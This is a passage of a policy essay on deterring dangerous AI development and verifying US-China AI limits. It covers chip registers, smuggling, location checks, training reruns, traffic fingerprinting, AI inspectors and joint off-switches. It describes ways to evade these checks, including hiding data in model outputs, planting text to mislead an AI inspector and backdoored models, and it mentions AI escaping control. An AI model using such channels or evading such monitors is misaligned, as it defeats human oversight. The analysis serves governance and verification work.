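Laboratories could respond by improving their security. Researchers at RAND have defined five levels of protection for AI models. The highest, level 5, is meant to withstand the best-equipped states. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes these attackers as organisations with more than 1,000 staff that can spend years on one operation, hacking a project while recruiting its employees and tampering with its hardware. A laboratory that could keep out such an organisation would protect its model from theft, but foreign governments would also see much less of its work.

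Delaney writes that those who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not pursue level 5 security, because weaker security lets rivals see more and makes cyberattacks more effective, which reduces their need for missiles. Those who prefer the race, he says, should harden data centres in advance and invest in distributed training. He presents these as the implications of each view and does not say which one the United States should choose.

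This recommendation is awkward for supporters of MAIM because a rival that can watch a project can probably steal from it too. The United States would give up part of its lead to reassure China, and a stolen model might then pass to others who could misuse it.

Level 5 security could create a danger of its own, because it would protect a project's network without hiding its buildings. Satellites would still show a gigawatt of computing capacity after spies inside had lost their access. A nervous government would then know how much computing capacity its rival had but little about how the rival was using it, unless the owner agreed to checks that could show this without exposing the model.

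## Technical mechanisms that deterrence and treaties both need

The owner of a gigawatt of computing capacity can reassure a rival only by showing how many chips it has and what they are computing. Treaty inspectors would need this information to enforce a limit, and a government would need it to decide which project to threaten. Engineers are working on tools to collect this information and on ways to halt a project without attacking it. Some of these tools are in use, while others exist only as designs.

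### Registers, export controls and smuggling

A chip register starts at the factory, where the manufacturer records each chip's serial number and first buyer. Later owners report where they keep the chip, when they move it and who buys it from them. Hendrycks and colleagues would base the register on export licences. A seller would name the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale and relocation.

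The United States already has part of such a system. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports that have both civilian and military uses, but its records become less complete as a chip changes hands. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) traces how Nvidia's chips reach their users. Some customers buy from Nvidia or from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro. Others buy through a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a later resale only if they knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips, although the rules forbid willful ignorance. Foreign resellers are liable under American law, but BIS would often need foreign governments' help to see their records.

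Smugglers can also forge shipping documents, so Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks low in effectiveness. They want exporters and accredited private auditors to do much of the checking, because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The United States does not yet have a system for accrediting such auditors.

The export controls keep changing. In January 2026, after the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, a House committee voted 42 to 2 for tighter rules. According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), the bill would require a licence for chips above one level of power and ban exports of chips above a higher level to countries of concern. By December, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China. Congressional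 leaders had also agreed that the annual defence bill would include a ban, lasting at least 18 months, on selling China the next generation of chips.

Estimates of smuggling are very rough. Scher and colleagues' estimate for China ranges from 100,000 to 1 million H100s. Known cases provide only a minimum. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites Senator Mike Rounds' office as saying that reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. At about $31,000 per H100, the 2025 price implied by Scher and colleagues' figures, $800 million would buy roughly 25,000 chips, or fewer if smugglers charge a premium. In one data centre, 25,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in just under four months. The networks probably supplied many buyers, though, so any single project may not have received that many.

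Other cases suggest that the minimum is well below the true figure. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* cites a congressional committee as saying that three people were charged over billions of dollars' worth of chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. Rounds' bill, which the Senate has passed, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. The reward might encourage reports from people inside reselling companies whose paperwork looks perfect.

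### Checking that a registered chip is where it should be

The most direct check is to visit the data centre and compare a random sample of serial numbers with the register. A cheat might prepare for this by installing fake servers. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment that accuses three men affiliated with Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used non-working replica servers, complete with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment that had already gone to China. During an inspection, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

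Inspectors can guard against this by testing whether the machines work and electronically checking the identity of a powered-on chip. Many advanced chips contain a secret key for this purpose. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip uses the key to digitally sign it, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A plastic replica with a convincing sticker cannot produce a valid signature.

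Video inspections are cheaper, but a cheater might replace the live feed with AI-generated video. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors ask staff to do unpredictable things on camera, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack. They also warn against concentrating inspections of any kind on declared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency focused on declared sites in Iraq in the 1980s and failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme.

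Under another method, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office for inspection. An owner who had sold the chips abroad would struggle to get them back in time. If 5 per cent of a company's 10,000 chips have gone to China, a request for 60 randomly chosen chips has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one that is missing.

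Avellar and Grunewald expect these requests to be a small burden, because data centres already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 chips in which about 0.45 per cent needed physical replacement each year. At that rate, an owner of a million chips would replace 4,500 a year, and 60 extra removals would hardly matter. An owner of 10,000 chips would replace only 45, so the requests would more than double the work. Embassies would also need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake chip. Nobody uses this method to enforce export controls yet, although it requires no new technology.

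### Measuring distance by signal delay

A government can check a chip's location more often by timing its replies. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes.

The delay sets a limit on the distance because light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km. In general, with the round trip t in milliseconds,

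maximum distance in km = 200 × t ÷ 2

The chip may be much closer than this, because internet cables seldom run straight, equipment along the way delays messages, and signing takes time. A short delay shows that the chip must be nearby, but a long one proves very little about its location. A cautious inspector would also allow for radio links, which carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond and would extend the limit to 1,500 km.

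*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to narrow down a chip's location using several landmark servers. The delay measured for each server gives a circle around it, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. Information about the surrounding network can support the result but is not enough by itself.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect an accuracy of tens to hundreds of kilometres, which they consider enough to identify the country. Whether it is enough depends on the location. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is at most 400 km away over fibre, so it cannot be in China, because even the Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. But Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so to rule out China there, the server would have to be very close to the data centre and the reply would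 have to arrive in about a millisecond.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware, the basic software built into the chip, would cost less than $1 million to develop. Running the landmarks would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly for its newer Blackwell chips first. A firmware update can also reach chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart point out that if the check required newly designed chips, those chips would take more than a year to make up most of the world's stock.

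An owner can undermine the method by slowing a chip's replies, which makes its location unclear, or by using an unusually fast connection, which can mislead an inspector who assumes ordinary internet speeds. The speed of light still limits how close a distant chip can appear, but only if the chip's secret key stays inside it and nobody has tampered with the landmark. The method also can't locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip has to be running and connected to reply. A rule therefore has to require an inspection or penalty when a chip doesn't reply, or a smuggler can leave it disconnected without consequence.

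### The Chip Security Act

American legislators want to make checks like these compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require every exported advanced AI chip to have a safeguard against diversion. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. The same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

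Nvidia belongs to that association, but its engineers may disagree. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do what the bill requires. Nobody put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it. The company's later conduct supports his account, since Eastland reports that it will require foreign "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to install software that can track the location of Nvidia's processors for US government audits.

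In early December, congressional leaders agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the defence bill, but it had not yet become law. Even if it passes, it may not lead to location checks by signal delay. Laiba Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the March version, which lets the Commerce Department choose among several safeguards and gives it up to a year to impose one. One option is "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who admits to having no legal experience, objects that an owner who can predict an inspection can prepare for it. The objection is sound, but the Commerce Department could meet it by keeping the dates secret.

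The Act would cover only chips that go abroad. Washington could find out that a chip sold to a company in Malaysia had moved to China, but Beijing would learn nothing about data centres in Texas, and neither government would learn where Huawei's chips are. Tracking exports may be enough for a country that wants to keep its chips from a rival or from terrorists. A treaty between the United States and China would need a register of the chips that each country makes and keeps at home, which neither can obtain through its own export laws.

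### Repeating a sample of the work

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can ask the owner to account for what the chips do. A check on a training run might go as follows.

1. During the run, the owner regularly saves a copy of the model. Each time, it sends the inspectors a cryptographic commitment, the short string that fixes the data without revealing it. It does the same for its code and training data.
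2. After the run, the inspectors choose some of the intervals between saved copies at random.
3. The owner sends the code, the data and the saved copies for those intervals to a computer that both sides guard.
4. That computer confirms that the files match the commitments, repeats the training for each interval, and compares its result with the next saved copy.

The commitments prevent the owner from inventing a harmless history later, when it knows what the inspectors want to see, and the random choice prevents it from keeping honest records only where they will look. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals, and the owner used 20 of them for other work and made up the records for those 20. If the inspectors repeat 150 intervals chosen at random, the chance that they include at least one false record is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95 per cent.

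That check would repeat 15 per cent of the run, which is a lot of computing. If the owner saved the model a hundred times as often, checking 150 intervals would repeat only 0.15 per cent of the run, with the same chance of catching a given share of false records. But the owner would have to store 100,000 copies instead of 1,000. For a model with a trillion weights, at two terabytes a copy, storage would rise from 2,000 terabytes to 200,000. The two sides would have to agree on a balance between computing and storage.

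They would also have to agree on what counts as a match. AI chips round their results, and the rounding can depend on the order of the sums, so an honest owner may get a slightly different answer when repeating a computation. Tolerating small differences would give a cheat some room to hide. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports progress on this problem. A finished model can already produce exactly the same output each time if the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software designed to make its model's results repeatable with little loss of speed.

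A cheat may instead leave the forbidden training run out of its records. Suppose an owner secretly uses a quarter of its chips this way. If it claims they were answering customers, it has to supply questions and answers that account for a quarter of the data centre's computing time, and inspectors who rerun a sample must get the same answers. If it claims they were idle, power meters will show that they were running.

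The owner could also overstate how long its permitted work took. If inspectors think that the best engineers can use 40 per cent of a chip's theoretical speed, but the owner has secretly reached 50 per cent, it can finish the declared work in four fifths of the expected time and use the remaining fifth for something else. Baker and colleagues therefore list estimating how efficiently a job could run as an unsolved research problem. They also want tests to detect code and data designed to pass a partial rerun of the work while hiding a violation.

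Hardware faults can also leave gaps in a data centre's records. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. A single gap should therefore lead to more samples and questions, because treating each one as proof of cheating would produce false accusations every day.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves

The owner's records are more useful if inspectors can independently check that they are complete. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every data line between a data centre and the outside world. The device would produce short strings, called commitments, for all the traffic and send only these to the inspectors, while the owner kept the traffic itself. Inspectors could later pick strings at random, and the owner would have to send the matching data to a secure facility and show which declared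 job it came from.

The number of random challenges needed does not grow with the size of the data centre. If the owner has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 challenges have about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^3,200) of catching at least one false record, whether the data centre handled a million records or a trillion.

The harder problem is building a device that both sides trust. The owner will worry that the device sends its secrets to the inspectors, and the inspectors will worry that the owner has made it ignore some of the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues cite a recent survey that found no single technique can adequately protect a chip against tampering by a highly capable adversary during design or manufacture. They therefore avoid relying on any processor that both sides would have to trust.

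They use optical splitters instead, simple pieces of glass that divide a beam of light and give each side a copy of the signal. The owner can then confirm that only the agreed strings go to the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that the owner has not altered them. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two, so neither side can choose the result or hide a message in it.

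The largest remaining gap is in the AI model's output. Small variations in its answers could carry hidden information, even after inspectors rerun the work to check it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token, a piece of text roughly the length of a short word, could hide about 0.1 bits. In the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would leak in under three days. Making results exactly repeatable would close most of this gap.

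Nobody has yet built the full device. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, which is very little compared with the cost of a large data centre. They also want specialists to try to defeat the device. Someone would also have to watch the building in case the owner had installed a line that bypassed it.

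The design is better suited to catching a secret training run than an intelligence recursion. A developer that trains a forbidden model usually wants to move it out of the data centre and use it. In an intelligence recursion, thousands of AI systems could do research inside one data centre for months while sending out almost no data. To detect them, inspectors would need to measure the work being done, perhaps by recording the traffic between chips, a method that Cankaya and colleagues are still developing.

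### What undeclared chips do to the result

All these checks apply only to chips that inspectors know about. In Scher and Thiergart's example, the 3 per cent of chip time that inspectors could not confirm was enough for just under 10^24 operations. If the owner has another 5,000 H100s in an unregistered warehouse, those chips can perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in the same 90 days, more than 15 times what the owner could hide at the declared site. Raising inspectors' coverage of the declared site from 97 to 100 per cent would make almost no difference to the total number of hidden operations.

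A small error in a national register could matter too. Suppose a country has the equivalent of 5 million H100s and its register is 99 per cent complete. The missing 50,000 chips could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 58 days. Governments could not verify a treaty limit well below 10^26 FLOP with this register alone. They could raise the limit, improve the register, or rely on satellites and espionage to find the missing chips.

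Undeclared chips also weaken a threat of sabotage, because they would survive an attack that disabled every declared data centre. But a complete register of large groups of chips would also be a list of targets. Supporters of MAIM might welcome this, because they want AI projects to stay vulnerable. A government that has followed Mazarr's advice to hide and disperse its chips would lose much of that protection by declaring them. It might let inspectors read the list at a guarded site but not copy it, though they could remember the largest entries.

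### An AI inspector that returns only a verdict

Repeating the work can show that the owner described it truthfully, but someone still has to judge whether the work was allowed. Under a rule against intelligence recursion, for example, an inspector would have to read the code and decide whether the AI systems were writing ordinary software or designing their successors.

To protect the developer's secrets, Hendrycks and colleagues would give this job to an AI system. It would run inside the data centre, study the code and the commands staff had given, and release a short report or just a verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant". The people guarding the machine would then erase its memory.

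A verdict of this kind reveals very little data. One yes-or-no answer a day adds up to 365 bits a year, while a two-terabyte model contains 16 trillion. But even a few bits can be valuable if the inspecting state chooses the question. It could ask whether the model had passed a certain test of cyberattack skill, then ask about harder tests until it had measured its rival's progress. To prevent this, the two sides would have to agree on the questions in advance.

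Both states also have to trust the AI inspector. The inspecting state has to believe a verdict of "compliant", even though the owner may have tampered with the inspector or planted text in the files to mislead it. The owner could face sanctions or sabotage if the inspector wrongly reports "not compliant". Neither state would accept a model that the other had trained in secret, because it might contain a backdoor, a hidden flaw that changes the model's behaviour when it meets a particular signal. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that developers might announce, truthfully or as a bluff, that their own models contain backdoors, to discourage thieves. This suggestion would make states slower to trust an inspector supplied by a rival.

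The two states could reduce the problem by choosing a model together and examining how its developers trained it. Each would keep a commitment to the approved version, so neither could replace it unnoticed. They would run it on a machine that both guarded, with optical splitters on the output so the owner could see everything that left. Each side could also secretly mix test cases into the files, some harmless and some in clear violation, to measure how often the inspector was wrong. Baker and colleagues list such jointly secured computers among the things states still have to build.

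Each state might also bring its own AI inspector, and the treaty could treat only a joint finding as a violation. Suppose that each inspector wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless sites. With 350 large sites checked once a month, one inspector would raise about seven false alarms every month. If the two made independent mistakes, a joint false alarm would occur only about once in seven months. However, more real violations would escape. If each inspector independently missed 10 per cent of violations, both would detect only 81 per cent. Inspectors trained on similar data would also tend to make the same mistakes, so the reduction in false alarms would be smaller.

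In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues called inspection by AI systems "speculative but increasingly plausible". AI systems have since become much better at analysing code, but that does not necessarily make them more trustworthy inspectors. The same paper describes the methods for controlling an AI system's behaviour as only moderately dependable, and an AI inspector would rely on those methods too.

### Joint off-switches and limits built into chips

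If inspectors find a violation, other governments may want to halt the project at once. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one way to make that possible, using chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new digital signature from an authority. The authority could disable the chips by withholding the signature, much as an iPhone's owner can remotely disable it after a theft.

Two states could turn this into a joint off-switch by making each chip require a signature from both. Either could then halt the other's project by refusing to sign. This arrangement would most reassure a frightened rival, but it would also give that rival power over hospitals, banks and anyone else who used the same chips. If each state could shut down the other's chips, fear of retaliation in kind might discourage abuse.

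If the chips stopped only when both states agreed, their owner would be much safer, but the arrangement would be nearly useless to a rival trying to stop the owner. It could still help if an AI system had escaped its owner's control and the owner wanted it stopped. A middle option is to give the power to a panel, with perhaps three of five members able to stop the chips. The two governments would then argue about who sits on the panel.

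The states would also have to choose how long each permission lasts. A cluster of 100,000 H100s performs about 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so with weekly permissions it could complete another 2.4 × 10^25 operations after the last signature. Hourly permissions would reduce that to about 1.4 × 10^23, but a short failure of the signing system could then stop AI services across a country, which would make the system an attractive target for sabotage.

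Chips can also have more limited restrictions. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a chip might shut down if it left its permitted region, or connect only to chips on an approved list, which would make it harder to assemble a large secret cluster. It might also need special permission for training. The training restriction would do little against an intelligence recursion, which consists largely of running existing models. Scher and Thiergart discuss a separate security device beside the AI chip that could enforce such rules, and they note that officials may not need to locate a chip they can control remotely.

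Some of the components already exist. The H100 has security features that check its software and protect customers' data, and Hendrycks and colleagues think firmware updates could adapt them for national security. They aim to reduce the number of working chips that reach smugglers and terrorists, and don't claim the result would be perfectly secure. A state with thousands of chips, skilled engineers and plenty of time would have a much better chance than a smuggler of removing the restrictions.

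China might also refuse to buy chips that the United States could turn off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its products had backdoors. Export rules that put an American-controlled switch in every chip would give Chinese customers one more reason to buy from Huawei, whose chips the United States could neither track nor turn off. A joint switch would have to cover both countries' chips, and each side would have to let the other examine its designs.

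Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use "off-switch" to mean all the technical, legal and institutional arrangements that the world would need to stop dangerous AI development on demand, of which the chips are only one part. Somebody must have the authority to order a halt, know which chips it covers, and be able to tell whether the owners have obeyed. Barnett and Scher favour an eventual halt, but they argue that people who doubt the need for one should still want the ability to halt, because the same arrangements would help against terrorism and instability between states.

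For deterrence, a joint switch might ease the conflict between security and vulnerability. The owner could strengthen its defences against every intruder and still leave its rival an agreed way to stop the project. The rival would have to be confident that the owner had not secretly disconnected the switch, so it would want regular tests and probably inspectors in the building. The two states would then have agreed to most of what a treaty would require.

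### How ready the mechanisms are

The table shows how far each mechanism had developed by December 2026. An exporter can impose some of them on foreign buyers as a condition of sale, but applying any of them to chips that a rival makes itself requires the rival's consent.

| Mechanism | Needs consent? | Use for deterrence | Use for a treaty | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and export controls | Not for a state's own exports | Estimate a rival's capacity; keep chips from terrorists | Establish which chips owners must account for | In use, with large gaps after resale |
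| On-site inspections | Yes, though a seller can require it | Find diverted exports; identify harmless sites | Compare declared chips with the register | Established, but open to staged evidence |
| Random return requests | Yes, though a seller can require it | Find diverted exports | Test a sample of the register | Proposed; needs no new technology |
| Location checks by signal delay | Yes, though a seller can require it | Notice exports that have moved to a rival | Confirm that chips stay at declared sites | Early H100 prototype; Nvidia is developing its own version |
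| Repeating a sample of the work | Yes | Let an owner show that its project is permitted | Enforce limits on training | Research stage; exact repetition works under fixed conditions |
| Recording traffic in and out | Yes | Support an owner's account of its work | Detect results from undeclared work | Detailed design; nobody has built the full device |
| AI inspection | Yes | Check a suspicious project before deciding on sabotage | Judge compliance without exposing secrets | Speculative |
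| Limits built into chips | Yes, though a seller can require it | Make smuggled chips less useful | Hold chips to permitted uses | Some components exist; weak against a determined state |
| Joint off-switch | Yes | Halt a project without breaking in or bombing it | Halt a violator's project | Concept only |

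## Whether there is a clear point at which to act

Even a full account of what a rival's chips are computing would not tell a government when to attack. The government must first decide which activity it will not accept, and the rival has to know. David Abecassis of MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. The rival cannot commit the unwanted act without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
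3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. The rival believes that the state is able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival believes that the state is willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain.
7. The rival takes costs and benefits into account when it decides.

Conditions four to seven concern the threat. Even a strong threat achieves little if nobody can tell what would trigger it. Abecassis considers the lack of a sound red line the main problem with MAIM.

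### Intelligence recursion as the line

Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja write that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were building the next generation of AI fully autonomously. This line would allow AI-assisted research as long as people still took part.

Whether the line meets the first condition depends on the word "fully", because a laboratory might gain a decisive speed advantage while people still do some of the work. Suppose AI does a share f of the research 100 times as fast as people, who do the rest at their usual pace. Research as a whole then goes

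1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ 100)

times as fast as before. With half the work automated, it goes about twice as fast. It goes ten times as fast when f reaches 91 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues used a tenfold speed-up to show how a decade of progress could fit into a year, and on these figures a laboratory could reach it without crossing their line.

The formula is crude, since it ignores shortages of computing power and treats research as a fixed list of tasks done one after another. But laboratories have already run into the bottleneck it describes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's AI model Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the constraint. The formula also partly supports Hendrycks, because automating the last tenth of the work would raise the speed of research from about 9 times the original to 100 times.

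METR (2026) raised the same concern in its May review of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected that the argument did not account for a large acceleration in research before full automation, but METR accepted the conclusion for the models of the time.

A state could also evade a line drawn at fully autonomous research by having one employee approve each new experiment after a glance. The research might still go almost as fast.

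### A line that comes late

Abecassis objects that a government that waits until a rival deploys AI systems capable of a recursion has waited until the last possible moment. Some people find it plausible that the recursion would then move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer this, as they answered Arnold, with projections that allow months or years.

If those projections are right, the watching government would have some time to act. But at tenfold speed, its rival would gain ten months of progress for every month the government spent investigating and deciding. The danger of losing control is harder to answer. Hendrycks and colleagues write that controlling a recursion requires controlling its first step. They expect that people who started one at full speed would probably lose control of it, even with the best existing safeguards. A government that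 believes this has a strong reason to act before the recursion begins.

Hendrycks and Khoja's second answer is that if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, the inspections that MAIM encourages would let states enforce earlier lines with wider safety margins. Abecassis had already called this kind of argument circular. States are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but the threat depends on a line they cannot monitor without inspections.

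He sees one way out: threatening things with no clear link to dangerous AI until the rival admits inspectors. He thinks this may be unprecedented, and states have good reason to resist blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with espionage and a loosely defined line, then make the line more precise as inspections improve. That makes the argument less circular, but it leaves the line weakest at the start, when neither state has seen how the other reacts.

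### Automation by small steps

A rival may advance without ever visibly crossing a line. In what strategists call salami slicing, an aggressor takes what it wants in pieces, each too small to justify a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear strike. Delaney adds that the United States could increase its computing capacity and the size of its training runs gradually enough that China never saw a sudden change that called for intervention.

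Under the earlier formula, sabotage is worthwhile when p × s × L > K. With L at 1,000, s at one half and K at 200 for a missile strike, the strike is worthwhile once p, the chance of disaster, exceeds 40 per cent. Suppose p starts at zero and each step by the rival adds 2 percentage points. Each step adds only 10 to p × s × L, but after 20 steps any further one would justify the strike. A government that kept track of the total could therefore still decide when to act, but it would have trouble persuading its allies, its public and the rival that the twenty-first step was different from the twentieth.

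This problem is smaller for responses with smaller downsides. Quiet interference with a downside of 10 becomes worthwhile once p exceeds 2 per cent, so a government could answer small steps with small acts of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend roughly this.

### What the laboratories measure

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their own research AI was doing. These figures are the best public evidence on whether automation happens suddenly or gradually.

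Anthropic's index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where no person is involved. At AL3 the AI does large parts of the task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached AL4 by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above. None had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AL5 would require an AI system to find a problem, decide what to do, then build, test and deploy a solution by itself.

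IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from Slack messages and other work records from July, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were, so both the evidence and the ratings came from Anthropic's own product.

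The scale could have produced much of the apparent jump from under 1 to 26 per cent. A task counts towards the 26 per cent only when it passes from AL3 to AL4. If many tasks were just below that boundary in February, steady improvement in Claude would have moved many of them across it within a few months.

OpenAI claimed on 6 September to have reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements. Until June, its AI agents had worked fewer hours in total than the people in its research organisation. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every human workday.

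The agents still needed help, with staff intervening at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output, and people still chose the research priorities. OpenAI cautions that the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks, so research as a whole probably won't speed up as much as these figures suggest.

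Both companies' figures show a steep trend, with no visible threshold so far. When OpenAI's agents began to work more hours than its researchers, nothing changed that a foreign government could see from outside. Public tests are little better as a warning. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had effectively mastered the test fifteen months later, so it could no longer measure further progress.

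It is uncertain where this trend will lead. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers take AI's growing part in research at leading companies as a sign that full automation is coming. Hendrycks could still be right that the final stretch before full automation would be a real break from earlier progress. The 2026 figures cannot settle this, because neither company claims to have reached that stage.

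The figures also make the second condition, that a state can monitor the line, look harder to meet. Hendrycks and colleagues imagined a recursion with 10,000 copies of an AI. Anthropic already had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, so a spy who only counted agents might report that a recursion had begun. The spy would also need to know how much people direct the agents, which is hard to judge even from inside the company. Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and passes about 50 to human reviewers. The staff who give the agents their tasks also supervise them, but Anthropic's figures do not show how closely.

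### How far outsiders have checked

METR's May review shows why outside checks matter. Anthropic's risk report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR judged the survey weak evidence because of its small sample and broad questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR could find these problems because Anthropic had shared non-public material.

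The September index appeared without an independent audit. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic planned to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them about as much access as its own employees have. An evaluator chosen by Anthropic may satisfy the American public, but Beijing would probably want a say in the choice.

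Foreign governments might do better with several rough measures than with one index. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026) propose 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time, how often AI systems subvert their instructions, and how much of the research budget goes to capital, such as chips, rather than staff. They argue that no single measure tracks automation perfectly but several can make up for one another's weaknesses. They think outsiders could estimate the number of researchers and the distribution of computing power from public sources. If a laboratory kept adding computing power and releasing better models while its research staff shrank, a rival would have some reason to suspect heavy automation.

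They suggest that companies report the most sensitive measures to their governments in confidence. Two governments could then exchange totals for their whole industries. But a company would have a strong reason to keep its score low if it knew that a high score might lead to sabotage.

### Whether a vague line can deter

Abecassis's third condition is that a state can communicate its line clearly. Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs a precise line announced in advance. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. The law also constrains people with loose terms such as "reasonable". Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO's borders. Nobody has said exactly what would make a NATO country shoot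 one down, but he thinks Russia would be more aggressive if it were sure it would go unpunished.

A hidden line can discourage salami slicing, because the risk of crossing it grows with each step. Suppose the rival knows that there is a line and thinks it equally likely to lie at any of the next 20 steps. The first step then carries a 5 per cent risk of attack. If ten steps pass without a response, only ten possibilities remain, and the next step carries a 10 per cent risk. But after ten steps without a response, the rival may instead conclude that there is no line, and become more confident with each further step.

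The comparisons with cyberattacks and the law only partly fit. A blackout caused by a cyberattack would be obvious, and the United States could respond afterwards. Under MAIM, a state has to act before the harm occurs, against work it may barely be able to see. "Reasonable" works as a legal standard because courts decide disputed cases and people generally obey their rulings, but no court could settle a dispute between Washington and Beijing over whether a certain amount of automation was reasonable.

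Hendrycks and Khoja accept that vagueness has limits, and say that a threat to attack when a rival reaches "AGI" would not effectively shape the rival's expectations. They expect talks to make the line clearer over time, with each government explaining how it would respond to specific developments. If talks fail, the rival would learn from early acts of sabotage that it had gone too far.

Talks could help a lot in preventing honest misunderstandings. The two governments might agree, for example, that AI may write and test code but may not decide which new training methods to use, which is a much clearer limit than "recursion". Sabotage is a less dependable way to communicate a limit. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, and Iran blamed Israel. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, much closer to weapons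 grade than before. Iran had other motives, including its negotiations with the United States, but the attack did not persuade it to stop.

Hendrycks and Khoja therefore have a good answer to the claim that deterrence requires an exact threshold, but their answer to salami slicing is weaker, because a determined rival can accept both the vagueness and the early sabotage and continue anyway.

### Lines drawn earlier

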